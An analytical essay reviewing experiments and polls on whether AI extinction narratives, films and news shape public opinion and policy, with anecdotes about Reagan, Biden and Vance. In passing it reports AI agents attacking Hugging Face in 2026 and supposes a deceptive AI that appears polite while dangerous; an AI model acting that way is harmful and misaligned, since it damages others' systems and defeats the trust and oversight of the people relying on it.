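Critics often say that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from the harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

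The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this did not recur in the larger third experiment. People thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

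This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't distract readers straight away. It provides little evidence about the effects of years of films and news coverage, or about legislators, who have time for only a few bills and might be easier to distract.

Reading about catastrophe may also reduce people's faith in safety research. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about severe risks from AI. Afterwards, the readers had less confidence that testing can make AI safe, and a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. It was unclear whether they worried more about losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues didn't compare these changes with a control group. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which could explain part of the drop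 in confidence.

These readers took part in a side test within a study of 815 people. The main experiment found that describing AI in human terms, such as by saying that a model "thinks", made little or no difference to readers' opinions. A text's claims about AI may therefore affect opinions more than how human it makes AI sound.

Only one study seems to have tested the effect of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and Soares co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event where Soares presented the book and Kestin raised objections. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them could be matched across both surveys. On average, these 89 put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% beforehand and 56.9% afterwards, assuming that companies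 carried on largely unimpeded.

Most of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Nine of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimate, but none of the ten self-described experts did. The audience was far from typical, since 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no control group, so it is also hard to know how many raised their estimates because they felt it was expected of them.

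Even people who accept that a danger is real may do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. They find that concern rises more when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

No published experiment seems to measure whether a story makes people prefer restraint to safety research, or the reverse. Nobody seems to have tested how *AI 2027* or the recent documentaries affect opinion either. A test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group the race ending of *AI 2027*, another the slowdown ending and a third an unrelated story. Everyone would then divide a budget between enforcing a halt and alignment research, and do it again a month later. The two endings might have opposite effects, because the company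 aligns its AI only in the slowdown ending.

### What the polls ask

Supporters of a ban often quote a figure of 64% from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. The figure combines people who think nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable with people who think nobody should ever develop it. Someone who puts their hopes in technical safety research could easily belong to the first group. On a separate question, 64% also wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

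Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the 64%, but the 61% they cite from it is the share of Americans who saw AI as a risk to humanity. Many people, including Amodei, see the risk but don't want a ban.

The table compares the institute's survey with four others. They are Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a later Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and a Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams. Quoted words are from the survey questions.

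| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Support for "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe, or never |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Whether companies should wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
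| Same poll | Same | A ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Same poll | Same | A ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A pause on advanced AI until guardrails exist, plus a ban on superintelligence | More than two-thirds agree |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |

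Support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was safety standards instead of no regulation. Most people who prefer a ban to doing nothing would apparently prefer safety standards to a ban. The ban would have lasted only until research proved the systems safe, so a permanent ban like Sanders and Casar's might get less support. Their proposal did well in the Data for Progress poll, but voters were asked about a package that included a new regulator, and some may have mainly wanted the regulator.

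The 82% figure doesn't favor either strategy, because a campaigner for a ban and an alignment researcher could both agree that nobody should build a system they can't control. They disagree about whether anybody will soon be able to control one, which the question doesn't cover. In the same poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee one, so meeting this demand would take more safety research, a halt until the research succeeds, or both. Both figures are probably somewhat inflated, because people tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them.

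Answers about China also depend on the question. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of the 2,051 adults in a mid-September survey thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI development altogether. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended two days later, 73% said developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of the world, and 23% said the opposite. Many people must want both, and will choose safety if they have to pick one.

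### Whether opinion changed after the summer

The polls show no clear jump in concern after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In a different poll in May, 71% had said so, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two pollsters may have used different methods, so the lower figure isn't evidence that concern fell.

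Americans were already cautious in 2023. That year, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. A few weeks later, 63% said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*

Comparing answers to the same question from the same pollster is safer. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI had a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39% between August and September 2026, but with a sample of 1,277 people, a difference that small could be due to chance. Worry about AI had already risen before the incidents of 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier.

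Polls differ on which age groups worry most about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 41% of those under 35. In October, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported a poll in which 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over. The questions were not the same, but a candidate deciding which voters to talk to about AI would draw opposite conclusions from the two polls.

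### What candidates respond to

Voters can want slower AI and still choose candidates for other reasons. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this doesn't show how they would rank it against prices or health care. There is little good evidence on that ranking.

Candidates have paid more attention to data centers than to superintelligence. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that potential Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the subject of pausing AI. Candidates from both parties in the 2026 midterms were quicker to support pausing data center construction. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium.

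A recent poll found that 70% of voters opposed an AI data center in their community. Data centers are noisy and visible, so people don't need a film to imagine the problem. If these voters get their way, they could slow AI development even if they never worried about losing control of AI.

### Reagan, Biden and Vance

Ronald Reagan is the best-documented example of a leader influenced by a film about computers. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later he recounted the plot at a meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could really break into military computers like that. Vessey looked into it and told him a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months after seeing the film, Reagan signed a directive on computer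 security.

The steps from the film to the directive are unusually easy to trace. But Reagan's question was about hackers, not the danger of giving a computer control of nuclear missiles. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had been warning about insecure military computers since 1967. The film may have mattered mainly because it brought an existing expert warning to a president's attention.

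At Camp David in 2023, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the film gave Biden more to worry about, and Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. The film almost certainly didn't start the work on the order, because the White House announced in July, the month the film opened, that it was preparing one. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and heard about voice cloning, and these real uses of AI could have alarmed him just as much.

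Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked about a pause, he said he didn't know whether the United States should pause, because China might not. By mid-September 2026 he had told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

There is no evidence that the scenario led to the remark. The two were more than a year apart, several real incidents happened in between, and Vance took his image from a much older story. The administration also hasn't adopted the advice.

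Most of this evidence is what leaders and their aides said, or later told journalists. They may exaggerate a film's influence because a film makes a better anecdote than a briefing. We also rarely hear about leaders who watched the same films and did nothing.

### Incidents, resignations and jobs

*The Terminator* came out in 1984, so it can't by itself explain why concern about AI rose in the 2020s. Something newer must have caused the rise, although old films may affect how people interpret the news.

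Warnings from inside AI companies are one possible cause. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and, according to Miotti, warned that developers of superintelligence themselves think it could kill everyone this decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Several companies were calling for a slowdown at the time, and 69% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed news of these calls.

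Miotti writes that three days after Coxon's warning, more than 70 British parliamentarians publicly asked the prime minister to adopt a ban on superintelligence. Miotti's organization, ControlAI, drafted the bill they endorsed, so he has an interest in describing this as a wave of support. Three days is little time to persuade 70 politicians, so Coxon probably gave many of them a reason to speak up about something they already believed. Sanders and Casar had announced their own bill before Coxon resigned.

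Worry about job losses is a better explanation for the widespread dislike of AI. In the October poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 65% of Americans saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had found in March that seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Euronews (2026) reported that people in Britain feel more fear than excitement about AI and are particularly concerned about entry-level jobs.

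Hacking ranked even higher than jobs in the October poll, with 73% seeing a high risk. The attack on Hugging Face may have contributed, though people have worried about hackers for decades. All of these explanations rest on correlations, like the case against films. Someone who has lost work to AI may become more willing to believe that it could kill everyone, or someone who already dislikes AI may expect the worst from it on every subject.

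### Whether film images help people understand

The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* disliked the best-known stories about AI. They said popular culture polarizes opinion and distracts people from what the technology can do now. One said that vivid thought experiments are easy to talk about, but the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. *Scary Robots* adds that people who picture AI as a robot may worry about armed machines and overlook biased software.

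Films could also mislead people about loss of control. Their machines are often openly hostile, so viewers can see the danger coming. Someone who expects open hostility may not fear a polite program running in a data center, even though a deceptive system would also be polite.

Film images do help people quickly grasp an unfamiliar idea. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the pollsters' interviewer that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it. He didn't seem to take the film as a forecast, since he added that he didn't know where AI would end up.

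Carpenter argues that campaigners against autonomous weapons draw on an existing fear rather than create one by saying "killer robots", but she thinks the phrase affects media coverage. If so, film images may influence politics mainly by affecting what journalists choose to cover, and an experiment on individual readers would not detect that effect.

Nobody seems to have tested whether films mislead people about how humans might lose control of AI. If they do, it could matter a great deal for policy, because a voter who fears hostile robots might be satisfied with a ban on arming them while companies kept training more capable models.
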